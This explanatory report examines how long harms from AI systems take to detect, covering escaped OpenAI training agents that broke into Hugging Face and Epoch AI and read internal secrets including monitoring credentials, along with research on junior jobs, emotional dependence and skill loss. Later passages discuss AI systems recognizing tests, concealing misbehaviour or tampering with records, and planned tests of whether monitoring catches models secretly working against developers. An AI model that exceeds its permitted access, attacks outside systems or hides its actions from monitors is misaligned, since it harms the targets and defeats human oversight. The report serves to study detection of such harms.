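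Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents showing that people inside OpenAI had noted the Medicare access by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email the agency, which Kwon said was because it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the email went to a publicly listed address.

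Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems but did not know who was behind it. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it had itself been affected, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

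OpenAI may have had an earlier chance to catch the problem. California sued the company on 16 November, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) summarizes the state's allegation that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that staff took the activity for a normal part of the test and let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also dates the first signs to weeks before the attack.

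Detection has since become faster. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. This allowed it to warn the New South Wales government within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). In another case, on 20 September, OpenAI noticed an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened, according to California's complaint (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

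The target in the October case was a website belonging to Epoch AI, a research organization. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a secondhand account, Epoch AI spotted the traffic itself. Like Hugging Face, Epoch AI is a technology organization that watches its own systems closely, which many targets don't do.

### The cases missing from the table

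The table includes only break-ins that someone has found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose one break-in happens every month, and developers find half of them after one month and the other half after a year. Someone who counts the known cases after six months will see only those found quickly and put the average lag at one month, when the true average is six and a half months.

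Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents the company has not made public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then it had publicly reported 27 incidents. The state suggests that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", but it is trying to win a lawsuit, and losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean that the agent attacked anyone. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

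OpenAI is still searching, and its review goes back to November 2025 and involves about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. Information Age reports that the company uses around 7,000 specialized processors for the review and spends more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by early October, and the work could take months (IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026)). Logs can make such a search possible, but it can still be expensive, and a smaller company might not be able to afford one on this scale.

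### Why slow harms could take longer

A break-in happens at a particular time, and an investigator who finds it in a log can usually tell which agent was responsible. The slower harms that people worry about are mostly changes in common outcomes, which no one can detect from a single case.

The common argument that a shortage of unexposed people will slow detection is only partly right at present. According to Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust*, about half of Australian adults use ChatGPT, which leaves millions who don't. But non-users can still be affected by other people's use, such as when an employer decides that a chatbot can do the job they applied for. The shortage is real among students. A 2025 Higher Education Policy Institute survey found that 92 percent of British undergraduates used AI tools.

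Harms from AI systems are also harder to detect because the relevant data are private. Developers have the conversations, while employers, schools and hospitals have the records of what happened to people. Nobody routinely links the two in the way that the FDA's Sentinel system links prescriptions to diagnoses. There are good privacy reasons not to, but without those links even a developer searching its own logs in good faith may miss the harm.

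Models may also change before a slow effect appears. If a harm takes a year of use to develop and a company replaces its model every four months, each affected person will have used at least three models. A researcher who finds the harm may not know which version caused it, or whether the current version causes it too. The changes matter less if the cause is a feature all the versions share, such as being available at any hour.

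Finally, an AI system might hide what it does. Besides recognizing tests, an agent with access to a company's computers might be able to interfere with the company's records. Axios reports that during the July attack, agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including login details for a security monitoring tool's sensors. Reading login details does not alter a log, but investigators of AI incidents may eventually have to check that their records are intact.

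### Jobs for young workers

The debate about young workers shows that existing records can give an early warning without settling the question. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19 percent, although they found no widespread job losses.

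A relative decline of 13 percent compares employment in the exposed occupations with employment in other occupations, so it can occur without 13 percent of these workers losing their jobs. If employment in other occupations grew from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed occupations would fall from 100 to about 96. Most of the gap between 96 and 110 would be people whom employers never hired. They are hard to identify because nobody is told that AI is the reason a job was never advertised.

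The main rival explanation is that the economy changed at the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and advertisements for software jobs began to fall before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so a downturn affecting the whole firm should cancel out, and the result held when they left out technology firms. But a firm short of money may cut junior hiring first, and this method wouldn't entirely remove that effect.

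Other studies found little effect on the labor market. Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed much faster than during earlier waves of technology. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

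These results may be compatible. If workers under 26 make up 8 percent of an occupation and their employment falls by 13 percent, total employment falls by only about 1 percent. The first widely discussed warning came 33 months after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for such a diffuse effect. Researchers will take longer to agree on the cause, and probably won't until they can compare firms or countries that adopted AI at clearly different times.

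### Emotional dependence and distress

One of the first signs that ChatGPT was unsettling some users came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails. The writers said that the chatbot understood them as no person had and was explaining mysteries of the universe (The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reprinting a *New York Times* article). This resembles how doctors detected the harm from thalidomide, because the reports were odd enough for a few to stand out.

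In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these rough totals:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
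| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI's numbers are large, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. American government surveys find that about 5 percent of adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will have millions of suicidal people among them. The survey figure can't serve as a baseline for OpenAI's weekly count, because it covers a whole year and comes from asking people directly, while OpenAI could count only users who brought the subject up. ChatGPT could have increased distress, reduced it or had no effect.

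OpenAI could learn more by following the same users over time. A single weekly figure can't show a trend, and a later figure might differ only because OpenAI had improved its detection software, much as changes in hospital coding altered the apparent rate of self-harm.

Experiments have had a similar gap. In early 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show how they would have fared without one.

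*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the problem seemed to become more common over time. Users also rated these conversations higher than others. That is a reason to doubt that complaints and ratings will reveal dependence, so analysts have to look for it deliberately.

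### Loss of skill

Researchers have found short-term losses of skill fairly quickly because they can let people use AI and then test them without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand Turkish high school students practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam where nobody had AI. Students whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

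In a smaller trial published by Anthropic in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, and those without one averaged 67 percent. Both trials measured what people failed to learn over a short period, so they can't show whether people who learn with AI for ten years end up less capable or just skilled at different things.

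There is less evidence on whether experts lose skills they already had. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. Patients were not randomly assigned, and doctors may have chosen to use the AI on particular kinds of patients, so lost skill may not explain the whole decline.

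The Polish colonoscopies took place in 2021 and 2022, but the study appeared in August 2025. The clinics could measure the change only because they had recorded detection rates before they introduced the AI. Few law firms or newsrooms keep comparable records of how well people work without AI.

### How growth raises the cost of delay

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. A harm that began in 2023 and took two years to show would therefore have been discovered in a product with eight times as many users. At that rate of growth the number of users doubles about every eight months:

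users when the harm is found = 100 million × 2^(delay in months ÷ 8)

An eight-month delay gives 200 million users, a 16-month delay gives 400 million, and a two-year delay gives 800 million.

Latency makes this worse. Suppose that using the product harms one person in 1,000, and that the harm appears two years after first use. In October 2025, at most 100 million people would have been using it for that long, so about 100,000 cases would be visible. Another 700,000 would follow among people who had started more recently, even if everyone stopped that day. Jiménez Beltrán described the same build-up of harm still to come from asbestos and CFCs, but here it would have taken two years instead of several decades.

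The calculation is pessimistic in some respects. Many harms, such as dependence, might fade when people stop using the product. Growth also can't continue at this rate, since another factor of eight would take ChatGPT to 6.4 billion weekly users, more than three quarters of the world's population. But researchers know least about long-term effects during the years of fastest growth, so much of the exposure may come before there is any evidence.

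### What to expect for each type of harm

The estimates below are judgments based on the evidence above, and the ones for slow harms are little better than guesses.

| Type of harm | Likely time to a credible warning | Observation that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that users notice, such as deleted files | Days to weeks | Users who blame themselves or another program |
| Break-ins by agents | Days to months | Many old cases turning up in logs that a company had already searched |
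| Delusions or acute distress in individual users | Months to a few years | Health records that researchers can link to chatbot use |
| Loneliness, lost skills and fewer junior jobs | Years, with agreement much later | Trials that withhold AI from some groups, or measurements from before AI arrived |
| Harm that an AI system conceals | No basis for an estimate | Tests of whether monitoring catches misbehavior that a model tries to hide |

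Some of those tests are about to begin. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will have access to internal models and monitoring data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. If the safeguards miss much of this behavior, the estimate for break-ins is also too optimistic, because it is based on agents whose activity left a trace. None of the four projects ITPro describes covers loneliness, skills or jobs.
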